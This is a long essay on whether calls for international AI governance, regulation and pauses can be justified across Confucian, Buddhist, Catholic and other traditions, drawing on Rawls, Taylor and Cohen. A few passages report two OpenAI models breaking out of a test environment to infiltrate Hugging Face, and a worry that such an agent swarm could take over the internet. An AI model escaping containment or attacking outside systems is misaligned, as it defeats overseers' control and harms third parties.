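# Justifying the international governance of advanced AI across moral and cultural traditions

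## The three demands and the charge that their grounds are Western

Advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems and the even more capable ones their developers are trying to build. A few companies in a few countries make these systems, but the systems affect people everywhere, so those who want to control them tend to seek international rules. They usually defend their proposals by appealing to human rights or existing law. Critics answer that both developed in the West, and that a rule based on them gives a Confucian or a Muslim no reason from their own tradition to comply. If the critics are right, people in much of the world will see an international rule on advanced AI as somebody else's morality.

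### What people are demanding

A demand, in this debate, is a call that someone must do or stop doing something about advanced AI. Three of them matter most.

Multistakeholder governance is rule-making that governments share with companies, civil society and experts. The current example is the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The Dialogue is a limited example of multistakeholder governance because its participants do not write rules. People Matters' *'Every country has a seat at the table'* describes their mandate as exchanging experiences and developing common approaches.

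Government regulation means laws that developers must obey. In September 2026, US Senator John Kennedy proposed a bill that would require companies to build a "kill switch" into their models, as The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown* reported. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, replied that industries can regulate themselves.

A pause is a halt or deliberate slowing of development, with or without a stated condition for resuming. Senator Bernie Sanders called for one that same month, along with a ban on artificial superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability), in a statement carried in Alaska Native News' *‘Hit the Brakes’*. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies made a softer request in July, shortly after two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and infiltrated Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. ARY News' *'AI industry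 slowdown may be needed after security scare'* (2026) summarised their petition, "Pacing the Frontier", as a call to slow down. The petition's wording is more cautious. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development, but left open when to use them. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) reported a new round of calls on 23 November.

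People combine these demands. Representative Ro Khanna wants to ban AI that improves itself, which would halt one line of research, and he also wants mandatory liability and criminal penalties, which are forms of regulation. A good argument for the penalties might not support the ban.

### Grounds in rights and grounds in law

A human-rights justification starts from the premise that every person has certain claims on others simply by being human, such as a claim to life or to privacy. Some ways of building or using AI threaten those claims, so whoever can remove the threat has a duty to do so, whether or not any parliament has acted.

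A positive-law justification appeals to law that binds because a recognised authority enacted it or states agreed to it, whatever its moral merit. For example, a state must act because it ratified a treaty that covers the conduct in question. This argument needs no premise about what human beings deserve.

Human rights are both moral and legal. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 sets them out in thirty articles as a common moral standard, and later treaties made many of them legally binding on the states that ratified them.

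Policy documents tend to use moral and legal grounds at once. The standard example is UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which its member states adopted in November 2021. They describe it in the preamble as "based on international law, focusing on human dignity and human rights". Paragraph 13 bases the whole system of rights on the "inviolable and inherent dignity of every human", which is a moral claim. The next sentence refers to dignity and rights "as established by international law", which is a legal one. The Recommendation itself is not binding, and states apply it "on a voluntary basis". According to a UNESCO flyer, it protects rights already in binding law and "anticipates moral obligations yet to be codified".

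UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence offers some support for all three demands. Paragraph 47 describes the participation of different stakeholders as necessary, and its preamble recommends that states take legislative measures where required. A campaigner for a pause could cite the opening paragraph, which offers societies "a basis to accept or reject AI technologies".

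The drafters also worried that low- and middle-income countries had had too small a part in the debate on AI ethics, which risked neglecting local knowledge and value systems. But they let cultures differ only within the limits of human rights. Under paragraph 14, groups may define "quality of life" for themselves so long as the definition involves no violation of human rights or dignity. A critic will start with this limit, because it puts human rights themselves beyond discussion.

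### Legal, accepted, justified

Arguments about AI often confuse three separate questions: whether a demand has the force of law, whether people accept it and whether it is justified. Statutes and treaties determine whether it has the force of law. Votes, signatures and opinion polls show acceptance, which means that people or states endorse the demand, for good reasons or bad ones. A demand is justified, or has normative validity, if those it would bind have good reason to comply with it.

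UNESCO's Recommendation shows how much the answers to the three demands can differ. It creates no legal duty, but it is about as widely accepted as possible, since UNESCO counts 193 member states that adopted it by acclamation. A sceptic in any of those states could know both facts and still not know why the Recommendation deserves obedience.

Legal requirements can also change while the reasons for acting stay the same. Earlier in 2026, ARY News reports, the US government invoked national security to block the release of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and both companies complied until the orders were lifted. Lifting the orders left the companies free to release the models, but it did not change how dangerous the models were or whether holding them back had been right.

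Acceptance is an equally poor guide in the argument over a slowdown. In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slower pace, and Elon Musk agreed. President Trump called the warnings of catastrophe "a hoax", and the editors of *National Review*, quoted in The Week, suspected the companies of wanting rules that would entrench them. If endorsement made a demand valid, a pause would be valid in San Francisco and invalid in Washington. There is also no worldwide agreement to use instead. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) finds governments and companies divided about the risks, the safeguards and who should set them.

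Much of the best-known case for human rights in AI policy concerns their legal status and acceptance. The London policy institute Chatham House argues that human rights are already law, are supervised by courts and UN bodies, and have more international legitimacy than any other system of values. It adds that states are unlikely to agree on anything new because diplomacy has stalled. These are strong reasons for a negotiator to begin with human rights, but someone who doubts that rights are the right moral starting point learns from them only that many governments have signed up to human rights.

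### The charge, and Smuha's replies

The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha answers objections to the rights approach in *Beyond a Human Rights-based approach to AI Governance*. Critics, she reports, find human rights "too Western, too individualistic, too narrow in scope and too abstract". The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Research summary* (2020) of her paper explains each objection and her reply.

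The "too Western" charge is a complaint about empire, that powerful countries press one set of values on everyone else. Smuha replies that nations from across the world endorsed the Universal Declaration of Human Rights through ordinary diplomacy, and that frequent violations do not weaken the case that rights ought to hold everywhere. The first point is again about acceptance, in this case by governments, at a time when colonial powers still ruled much of Africa and Asia.

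She answers the charge of individualism by arguing that people who are free, healthy and educated are better able to care about the common good, and that most rights already allow for limits in the interest of others. This should reassure people who fear that rights make people selfish, but it is less convincing to those who put the community first. Because it defends the individual's right by its benefits to society, they will ask what happens to that right when society would do better without it. The philosopher Coeckelbergh (2025) thinks the deeper problem is that some cultures may not regard individual rights as important in themselves, however carefully lawyers balance them.

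The complaint about scope is that rights bind states in their dealings with individuals, while private companies build advanced AI. Smuha points out that states increasingly enforce rights between individuals and companies too, and Chatham House cites the UN's 2011 principles on business, under which companies have a responsibility to respect rights wherever they operate. Rights are also narrow in another way, which seems harder to fix. Pause campaigners stress the danger that people lose control of AI altogether. That would harm everyone at once, and a court that hears individual complaints after the event offers little protection against it.

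Smuha treats abstraction mostly as a virtue. A general principle can cover cases that nobody foresaw, and courts and legislatures gradually turn it into rules, though somewhat unevenly. But she warns that without concrete legal rules and better enforcement, a rights-based framework for AI may fail to achieve its purpose.

### Culture as a reason and culture as an excuse

In *Cultural Differences as Excuses?* (2020), Pak-Hang Wong criticises the defenders of the rights approach more than rights themselves. He argues that they either ignored cultural difference or left out what follows from it, which surprises him because human rights theorists had long discussed pluralism. He thinks this omission means the approach may not apply straightforwardly outside the West, a practical failing in something meant to work globally. He also thinks it leaves the approach philosophically incomplete, because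 a justification meant to hold for everybody should include an account of what part culture plays in it, even if culture plays none. Coeckelbergh develops the practical objection, noting that non-Western countries that see a global AI rule as colonialism by other means can block its enforcement as well as criticise it.

Defenders have since taken up some of this criticism. *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (2022) addresses the relativist objection and points to "a degree of cross-cultural support" for the underlying beliefs in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. Wong returned to the subject in *Global Governance of AI, Cultural Values, and Human Rights* (2025), still examining the approach's limits in relation to local values and listing open questions. A gap remains, because a Confucian text can be compatible with a right without giving Confucians a reason to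 uphold it. Even if they have such a reason, a further argument is needed to justify a halt on training AI models.

Wong takes the opposite danger just as seriously. He writes that "malignant actors" can claim that the local culture lacks a value, such as privacy, or that it holds a conflicting one, such as the view that state intervention is good. A government that wants to track its citizens with AI could quickly make either claim without asking them.

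The debate over "Asian values" is a precedent. Some politicians and writers held that Asian societies rank family, harmony and respect for authority above individual rights. *The Assault on Universal Human Rights from Intercultural Education* (2026), a critical review of such claims, cites the economist Amartya Sen and others, who found that authoritarian leaders often used culture as an excuse for violating their citizens' rights.

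This reply works against a leader who invokes a culture in bad faith, but not against a scholar or a village council that invokes it in good faith. Rights talk can also serve as a pretext. Coeckelbergh observes that the United States and the European Union speak of human rights in the context of their competition with China. An argument from tradition should therefore be judged by whether people who live by the tradition, including those who would bear the burden, recognise the argument as theirs, and not by the motive of whoever makes it.

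### Doubts that would survive agreement on rights

The philosopher Cansu Canca argues that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights would be inadequate for governing AI even if every culture accepted it. In *AI & Global Governance*, Canca (2019) gives the example of AI systems that diagnose disease. These systems serve the rights to life and to an adequate standard of living, but they need large amounts of patient data, which cuts into the right to privacy. If engineers can find a method that protects all these rights, a utilitarian or a Kantian would also approve of it, so the Declaration adds nothing. If they cannot, the Declaration lists the rights on both sides but provides no way to decide which should yield. Binding national laws are more specific, but they bring in interpretations that are not universal. In Canca's view, people do agree on rights, but only at a level of generality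 where they also agree about ethics.

Chatham House calls this sort of objection largely unfounded, because human rights law has a method for weighing claims. A UN committee asks whether there was an interference with a right, whether it was lawful, and whether it was necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. This is a fair defense of the law, though Canca was criticizing the Declaration. But the method doesn't set how much weight each claim gets, so a judge still has to decide, for example, how much privacy a year's earlier diagnosis is worth. A pause raises the same difficulty on a larger scale, since it might protect lives from a dangerous system but lead to other deaths by delaying medicines. Religious and philosophical traditions rank goods, so their adherents could help answer these questions instead of merely approving an answer.

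The legal scholars Yiyang Mei and Matthew Sag raise a different doubt, about whether the EU's AI law is a model of rights-based regulation. In *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, Mei and Sag (2025) compare EU and US rules on data privacy, cybersecurity, healthcare, labour and misinformation. They conclude that the EU invokes rights as a means of managing risk and keeping institutions stable, aims they trace to Europe's history of holding quarrelsome states together. Most academics regard the law as driven by fundamental rights, and many infer that other rights-respecting countries should copy it. Mei and Sag say the European approach has to earn its authority by evidence and argument, though they do not claim that the American one is better.

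Their reading of the history is open to dispute, and a law can protect both rights and stability. Still, people with quite different aims have voiced related suspicions. The campaign group Access Now, in *UN Global Digital Compact*, wants stronger rights protection and complains that the EU's AI Act is full of exceptions. If Mei and Sag are right, the charge of Western origin needs restating. Europe would be exporting more a local solution to European problems than a doctrine of universal rights, and a country with other problems would have even less reason to adopt all of it.

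### Why "Western" is a rough label

The charge is partly true. The 2026 review that defends universal rights acknowledges that the concepts in the declarations came from European and American thinkers such as Locke, Kant and Paine. UNESCO relies heavily on the concept of dignity, which has clear roots in Western philosophy and Christian tradition, according to Rueda and colleagues in *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics*.

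But an idea can originate in the West without belonging to it. *Exploring LGBTQ+ Bias in Generative AI Answers* (2024) quotes a passage in which the political scientist Jack Donnelly derives human rights from "the social, economic, and political transformations of modernity" and denies that they had deep Western cultural roots. On his account, Europeans needed rights when they acquired modern states and markets, and others came to need them for the same reason. The legal scholar Abdullahi An-Na'im writes in Carnegie Council's *The Validity of a Cultural Approach to Human Rights* (1996) that every human rights regime rests on some particular cultural framework. If so, coming from a particular culture is no reason to reject one view over another, and no view is culturally neutral.

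The non-Western half of the contrast is an even rougher category. Sen asked what values could unite Asia, which has about 60 per cent of the world's people, and called the wish to see it as one unit Eurocentric. Opinion on human rights does not divide neatly between Western and non-Western countries either. The 2026 review reports a 2023 survey of 36,344 people in 30 countries, in which Britain, France and Germany came near the bottom for agreement that human rights reflect the respondent's own values. The power to write AI rules follows a different division, between countries with advanced AI sectors and those without. IT-Online describes existing frameworks as mainly the work of the first group, which includes China.

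One could also refuse to test rights against culture. *A preliminary consequential evaluation of the roles of cultures* argues that consequences justify human rights better than cultural fit does. It argues this against philosophers who draw lessons from the ideas of community in Confucianism and in Ubuntu, a southern African ethic of shared humanity. The paper may be right, but somebody still has to judge which consequences are good and how good they are, and people rely on their existing moral outlooks to do that.

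So the charge does not refute the three demands, and the usual replies do not justify them to people who reason from other premises. Finding out whether such people have their own reasons to accept a demand takes several steps, each dependent on the one before. The first is to state the demand precisely, because a slogan is too vague to derive from a tradition's texts. The second is to decide whether everyone must share the same reasons or whether each group may reach the same rule by its own route, which philosophers call an overlapping consensus. The third is to decide who speaks for a tradition, which makes it possible to try deriving the demand from Catholic, Islamic, Confucian, Buddhist, Hindu, African and Indigenous premises. Objections about who decides and who pays come next, including poorer countries' claim to a right to development, since a rule can suit a tradition's values and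 still be unfair to its people. The last steps are to compare the results with what states and publics accept, and to take one case, a conditional halt on training the most capable systems, through the whole sequence.

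## Stating a demand precisely enough to test

An Islamic jurist or a Buddhist abbot can't usefully say whether their tradition supports "pausing AI", because the phrase could mean a six-month break in training the largest models, a permanent ban on superintelligence or a slower release schedule at one company. A good argument for the slower schedule might not support the ban. The jurist and the abbot could both sincerely endorse the slogan and then reject every specific rule proposed under it.

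A rule is easier to test because it forbids some acts and permits others, so people can break it and some will be worse off under it. A scholar can ask whether the tradition's own reasons justify that loss.

### Six questions

A demand becomes a rule once its supporters have answered six questions:

- Whom does it bind: one company, every developer above a certain size, or states?
- What must they do or stop doing? Training a model, using it inside the company and releasing it are different acts.
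- What triggers it? It might apply at once, or only after an accident or when a model passes some test.
- When does it end?
- Who enforces it, and who checks that people comply?
- Who bears the cost? Besides the developers, this could include patients who wait longer for a drug.

An answer is useful only if people can tell when its words apply. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes a promise from OpenAI's Charter, its published statement of principles, to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can) before OpenAI does. It is clear who must act and what they must do. But OpenAI would presumably decide for itself which rivals are value-aligned and how close is close enough, so a rival would struggle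 to prove that OpenAI had broken its promise.

Changing one answer can also change the moral question. The same paper describes the race between AI companies as a collective action problem, in which all of them would be better off cooperating but each believes defecting is in its own interest. A company that halts alone makes a sacrifice that may achieve nothing, because its competitors carry on. If all of them must halt together, each loses less to its competitors and the halt is more likely to work. A tradition could easily require companies to halt together without requiring any of them to halt alone.

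The letter that made "pause" a slogan was more specific than most of the demands that followed. Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. These terms answer, at least roughly, every question except the one about cost. Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* dropped the words "at least" and restated the demand as a six-month pause on models "larger than GPT-4", which is a different rule because a smaller model can be more powerful than a larger one.

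### What the recent texts leave open

The Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done safely and controllably, and until there is "strong public buy-in". The institute launched it on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). More than 71,000 people have signed, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the political strategist Steve Bannon, the retired US admiral Mike Mullen and the Pope's adviser on AI, Paolo Benanti.

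The two conditions for lifting the prohibition are its most developed part, but they are still loose. They don't specify how many scientists make a broad consensus or whose public has to buy in. A campaigner in California might be satisfied with the support of a majority of Americans, which would give people in Lagos or Jakarta no say.

Even the definition of the AI to be prohibited varies. The statement's introduction describes AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. The press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), changes this to "most" cognitive tasks. A company could therefore comply with a ban based on the first definition while violating one based on the second.

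*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' petition described earlier, came out on 28 July 2026, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. On its website, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the organisers list 1,171 employees, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. By September the number was close to 1,400. Their demand is easy to justify because they ask only for tools and nothing of developers. A scholar from almost any tradition that values foresight could approve of preparing for an emergency, but that approval would leave open whether anyone should ever use the tools, or on whom.

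Amodei went further that autumn. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote, though he added that pacing "does not mean halting model training". He proposed three steps:

1. AI companies give outside evaluators the sort of access that employees have. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
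3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

An outsider can check the first step fairly easily. The second depends on what counts as unchecked, and Amodei's outline of it gives no rate. In November he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), whose principles for legislation included speed limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors. In the same essay he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", so someone who cites him in support of a pause has misread him.

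The table adds two other kinds of text for contrast. One is a statute, California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). The other is OpenAI's June 2026 call for an international organisation that could slow AI development, reported in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. This call is the closest of these texts to multistakeholder governance, since OpenAI later said it hoped to develop the tools with other labs and the open-source community, in work led by the US government.

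| | Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Amodei, September 2026 | SB 53, as enacted in 2025 | OpenAI's proposal in Gizmodo, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Not stated | Nobody; a request to the US government | Frontier AI companies, then governments | Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations; extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers, by implication |
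| What they must do or stop | Not develop superintelligence | Support an international effort to build pacing tools | Admit evaluators; agree on standards and limits on pace | Publish safety documents; report critical incidents | Slow down |
| Trigger | None; applies at once | None given for using the tools | None for evaluators; "unchecked" progress for the limits | The thresholds above; for reports, an incident | "When needed" |
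| End | Scientific consensus and public buy-in | Not stated | No date in the three steps; he hopes for "an extra year or two" | No end date | When safety work can "keep pace" |
| Enforcer | Not stated | Not stated | Evaluators report; he asks governments to make the first step compulsory | State attorney general, with fines of up to $1 million per violation | The new organisation |
| Who pays | Not stated | Not stated | He says coordination would protect developers' commercial advantage | Mainly developers | Not stated in the goal |

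Of the five texts here, the most demanding is among the vaguest, and the most precise does not slow anyone down. Five is a small sample, but there is an obvious reason for the pattern. A legislature has to write something a court can apply, while a campaigner needs wording that thousands of people will sign.

A precise rule may still not work. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 and keeps another "for real". The lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws seem to share this doubt. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) in September, they asked the AI companies to work together voluntarily and called coordinated pacing "likely" the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

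Amodei's critics would fill in his last row differently. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* says that new companies would pay, because only established ones could afford to comply with the regulations. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) adds that a burden Anthropic takes on alone becomes a competitive advantage once the state imposes it on everyone else. The critics could be right about this even if the danger is real. The choice of enforcer raises a similar worry. According to The American Conservative, Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to be one of its evaluators, which makes Accenture a supplier of the company it inspects.

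### Facts, values and authority

People can still reject a complete rule because they dispute its factual, value or authority premises. The factual premises concern how dangerous the technology is and what the rule would achieve. The value premises concern what matters and how much. The authority premises concern who may impose the rule on whom.

Amodei's essay contains all three. His main factual premises are that AI has been improving much faster since about the summer of 2026, and that a more capable version of the AI agent swarm that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet within six to twelve months. He values human life, and he wants the cures that AI may bring and protection from its dangers. His authority premise is that governments may force other companies to accept what Anthropic accepted voluntarily, and that companies in democratic countries may set common standards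 and limits, with government support where the law makes that difficult.

Amodei also shows how a change in the facts can reverse a verdict even if values stay the same. He thinks that pausing "made little sense" in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He compares studying them for that purpose to doing psychology experiments on bacteria. Now he thinks an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

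Il Foglio disputes the factual premises. The July attack took place during a test in which OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards, and the newspaper objects that Amodei doesn't explain how he gets from there to the whole internet in a year. The objection seems mostly fair. He does mention that progress is accelerating, and he calls the scenario "my worry", but a worry is a weak basis for binding other people. Someone from a tradition that prizes human life above almost everything could accept his values and still ask for better evidence.

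How much evidence is enough is partly a moral question, and traditions include views on it and on whom to believe. Brian Patrick Green, a member of a Vatican working group on AI ethics, says that the people closest to the technology know best what it can do, so others should respect their judgment about the slowdown (Christian 2026, *Experts*). A non-engineer can reasonably accept a factual premise on that basis, but it's a poor basis for choosing an enforcer, because knowing what a machine can do doesn't give anyone the right to govern it.

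In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes roughly this objection. He agrees "absolutely" with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but denies that the industry should police itself, noting that Anthropic is currently winning the race. The objection counts more against voluntary coordination than against regulation. Amodei, as quoted in The American Conservative, calls regulation "the most effective method".

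The objection from China concerns authority too. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, as calling the essay an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system". A Chinese philosopher could believe everything Amodei says about the danger and still ask why companies in democratic countries should set the standards. Falcucci makes a separate, tactical point in a letter to *The Straits Times*, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, where he doubts that China will negotiate with people who call it a "grave danger". He may be right about what Beijing will accept, but that doesn't tell us whether the rule is justified.

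Sometimes a speaker gives several reasons for a position, and it's hard to tell which one the position depends on. Amodei argues against a pause on the grounds that authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are great, and AI can be built safely. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all relevant parties. If he says yes, his real objection is about enforcement, and a way to verify compliance might satisfy him. If he says no, verification wouldn't help, and the argument should be about the benefits or about whether anyone can build AI safely.

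### Agreement that depends on the wording

Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that he then said research was unlikely to slow, although companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. But Amodei wants to slow the improvement of the models themselves, so the two men disagree about what developers must do even though they agree on the word "pace".

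The signatories of the July petition disagree more widely. Mowshowitz collects comments from those at OpenAI in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Leo Gao says that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down". Dean Ball does not know whether a slowdown will ever be necessary, but he wants a plan for one. Micah Carroll thinks people may soon want an indefinite ban, while a colleague who posts as viemccoy is "not in favor of stopping". They could all sign because the petition commits them only to preparation.

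The petition's drafters had little choice about its wording, according to Mowshowitz. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, complained that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean today's security failures, while some signatories meant machines replacing humanity. Mowshowitz replied that the phrase was "maximally ambiguous on purpose" and said he approved of it. Soares also wanted the petition to mention an option to "stop". Mowshowitz agreed with that wording but thought many people would then not have signed.

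I think the defence works, because people who disagree about slowing down now can honestly agree to prepare. But it would be wrong to count their signatures as support for a slowdown.

 

The Statement on Superintelligence has the same weakness, and its press release shows where its supporters would disagree. In it, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, says the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", while Max Tegmark, the institute's president, says experts want to ban superintelligence. Bengio discusses how to "safely advance toward" it, whereas the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore calls building it immoral and "completely unnecessary" as well as dangerous. If scientists and the public were ever satisfied, Bengio would have a reason to lift the prohibition, but Moore, on his own wording, would still object that building superintelligence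 is immoral and unnecessary. Until then they can support the same rule on different grounds, and whether that justifies the rule depends on the standard of justification.

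## Choosing a standard of justification

Some philosophers would say that Bengio's and Moore's separate reasons are enough to justify a ban on superintelligence, since each man accepts his own. Others would answer that two people can agree on a rule and both be mistaken.

A standard of justification is a test for deciding whether the people a rule binds have good reason to follow it. Philosophers and lawyers have proposed at least six that could work across traditions. They designed most of these for human rights or for disputes within a single country, so some fit advanced AI badly.

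### Different reasons for the same rule

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the American philosopher John Rawls argued that people who can think freely end up with different religions and philosophies, and that a state could make them all share one only by force. He proposed that the citizens of a single democracy look instead for an overlapping consensus, in which they support the same principles of justice for different reasons.

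The principles have to be free-standing, meaning nobody needs a particular religion or philosophy to accept them. Each citizen then asks whether the principles also follow from their own beliefs. *Universalism with Humility* (Chen, 2008) quotes Rawls's comparison of the principles to "theorems" that people derive from their own basic assumptions. A Catholic might derive religious freedom from the belief that God wants faith to be freely given, and an atheist might derive it from the value of thinking for oneself.

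Rawls distinguished an overlapping consensus from a modus vivendi, a truce that each side keeps only while doing so serves its interests. The difference shows when power shifts. A Catholic who supports religious freedom for Catholic reasons will still support it after Catholics become the majority, but one who supported it only out of fear of the other side may not.

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor (1996), in *Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights*, extended the idea from one democracy to the world. In what he calls an unforced consensus, civilisations agree on norms of conduct "while disagreeing on why they were the right norms". He doubts they could agree on a name for the underlying value, since "dignity" may be too Western and "well-being" too vague, but he thinks this doesn't matter as long as people agree on how to behave.

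Taylor also separates a norm from the legal form that expresses it. "It is wrong to kill me" and "I have a right to life" forbid the same act, but the second treats the protection almost as my property, which I can in principle waive and help enforce. Critics such as former Singaporean prime minister Lee Kuan Yew tend to attack this legal form together with the individualist philosophy behind it. Taylor thinks a country could adopt either without the other, though he suspects both would need to change. On this view, a Confucian who dislikes citizens suing AI companies could still accept that companies must not endanger the public, and leave enforcement to a ministry.

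His best-known example comes from Thailand, where social reformers tried to ground human rights in Buddhism. The comparative philosopher Tim Connolly picks out the two Buddhist premises that Taylor found promising. One is that people must take responsibility for their own enlightenment, and the other is *ahimsa*, or non-violence, which forbids coercing others. From these a reformer can argue in three steps:

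1. Nobody can reach enlightenment on another person's behalf, so people need room to seek it for themselves.
2. A government that dictates how they think and live takes away that room, and does so by coercion, which *ahimsa* forbids.
3. The government should therefore use as little force as possible and leave people free in matters of conscience.

The conclusion is close to a Western right to freedom of conscience, but a Western lawyer would probably have started from the inherent dignity of the individual. Buddhist texts have no obvious equivalent of that idea, and it fits poorly with the doctrine that there is no permanent self. The Thai activist Sulak Sivaraksa concedes that the classical texts refer to duties, not rights, but according to Carnegie Council's *Sources of Human Rights in Asian Cultures* (1996), he infers the values behind human rights from core Buddhist principles such as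 generosity.

The Thai argument supports freedom from coercion much better than it supports equal pay. Taylor knew that some rights would be harder to ground in some cultures. Carnegie Council's *A Proposal for an "Unforced Consensus"* (1996) reports that he advised campaigners not to present rights such as gender equality as a radical break with the past, because that could provoke a fundamentalist backlash. This is sensible advice about persuasion, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to believe in gender equality.

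It is also unclear whether an agreement is between traditions or between particular doctrines within them. *An Overlapping Consensus* (2004) credits Taylor with distinguishing a tradition from what Rawls called a comprehensive doctrine, a worked-out view of life and morality. Buddhism contains many such doctrines. The Thai reformers held one, and a conservative monk could reject their argument and still be a Buddhist.

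### Whether agreement makes a rule right

The main objection to consensus is that people can agree on something wrong. The political theorist Andrew March, who defends the search for consensus, states the objection in a passage that Connolly quotes. On this view, the search may interest historians or help to keep the peace but has "no inherent philosophical or ethical interest". Chen similarly points out that nobody decides whether genocide is wrong by checking for an international consensus. He adds that the parties may have agreed by luck, in which case the agreement could disappear when their interests change.

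In Connolly's example, the major world religions may once have agreed that men should rule over women, but their agreement did not make it right. One reader of his post replied that there won't be a consensus on unjust terms, presumably because the victims would refuse. This is true only if someone asks the victims, and for most of history men did most of the speaking for the major religions.

Another reader compared moral traditions to ways of measuring a tower. One person uses trigonometry, another floats a balloon up on a rope, and a third counts the bricks. If they all get the same height, we trust the result more. Connolly answered that some ways of measuring are wrong. He is right, but the comparison still shows when agreement counts as evidence.

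Suppose each tradition is twice as likely to endorse a sound norm as an unsound one. If three traditions endorse a norm independently, their agreement makes the odds that it is sound eight times higher, but if all three inherited it from the same empire, the odds only double. If the people who endorsed the norm were the ones who gained from it, as when men endorsed men's rule over women, their agreement is hardly evidence at all. For the same reason, agreement among all AI companies that they should write the rules would be little evidence that they should.

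Consensus can show that a Buddhist, for example, has a Buddhist reason to comply with a rule, which a treaty or an opinion poll can't show. But it can't prove that the rule is right, and how good the Buddhist's reason is depends partly on how good the Buddhist premises are.

### A full list on a thin foundation

People also worry that if everyone has to agree on a rule, it can contain only what everyone already believes, which is almost nothing. The political theorist Michael Ignatieff accepts this for human rights, which he thinks can win universal assent only as a "thin" theory of the conditions for any life at all. The anthropologist Alison Renteln, whose work Chen describes, looked for principles that every culture already holds, and was willing to drop rights that she could not find this way. Her leading candidate was that retribution should be proportionate, which she thinks would rule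 out genocide. An AI rule made by her method might forbid building machines to exterminate people, which almost everyone already opposes.

Joshua Cohen, in *Minimalism About Human Rights*, thinks this worry comes from confusing two kinds of minimalism. Substantive minimalism limits the content of human rights to protection from violence and little more. Justificatory minimalism holds that the case for human rights should not be tied to one religion or philosophy. Cohen rejects the first and accepts the second. He argues that even a long list of rights can have a minimal justification, as long as we don't compile the list by keeping whatever different traditions have in common.

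Cohen argues that the drafters of a list of human rights should first decide what the list is for. In his view, it sets standards to which people everywhere can hold every political society. The drafters should then defend its contents in terms that don't depend on any particular religion or philosophy. For this defense Cohen proposes the idea of membership, which means that a society's institutions give due weight to each person's interests when they make decisions. The drafters know that people hold different religions and philosophies, but they ignore what these contain and how many people hold each one. Believers then work out for themselves how the list fits with their faith.

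This may take what Cohen calls "fresh elaboration". His main example is the Catholic Church, which once taught that error has no rights and that a state could therefore suppress false religions. At the Second Vatican Council in the 1960s, the Church kept its belief in human dignity but reinterpreted it to require freedom from coercion, even for mistaken people. A scholar who had only recorded Catholic teaching in 1950 would have left religious freedom off any list of shared norms.

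Cohen also sketches a Confucian example. Confucian ethics gives people duties as children, parents, subjects and officials. Someone who is enslaved, starving or afraid of arbitrary arrest can't carry out those duties properly, and so can demand protection on the basis of them. Cohen claims only that Confucians could support these rights without first becoming liberals. He leaves them to argue about whether this is the best reading of Confucianism.

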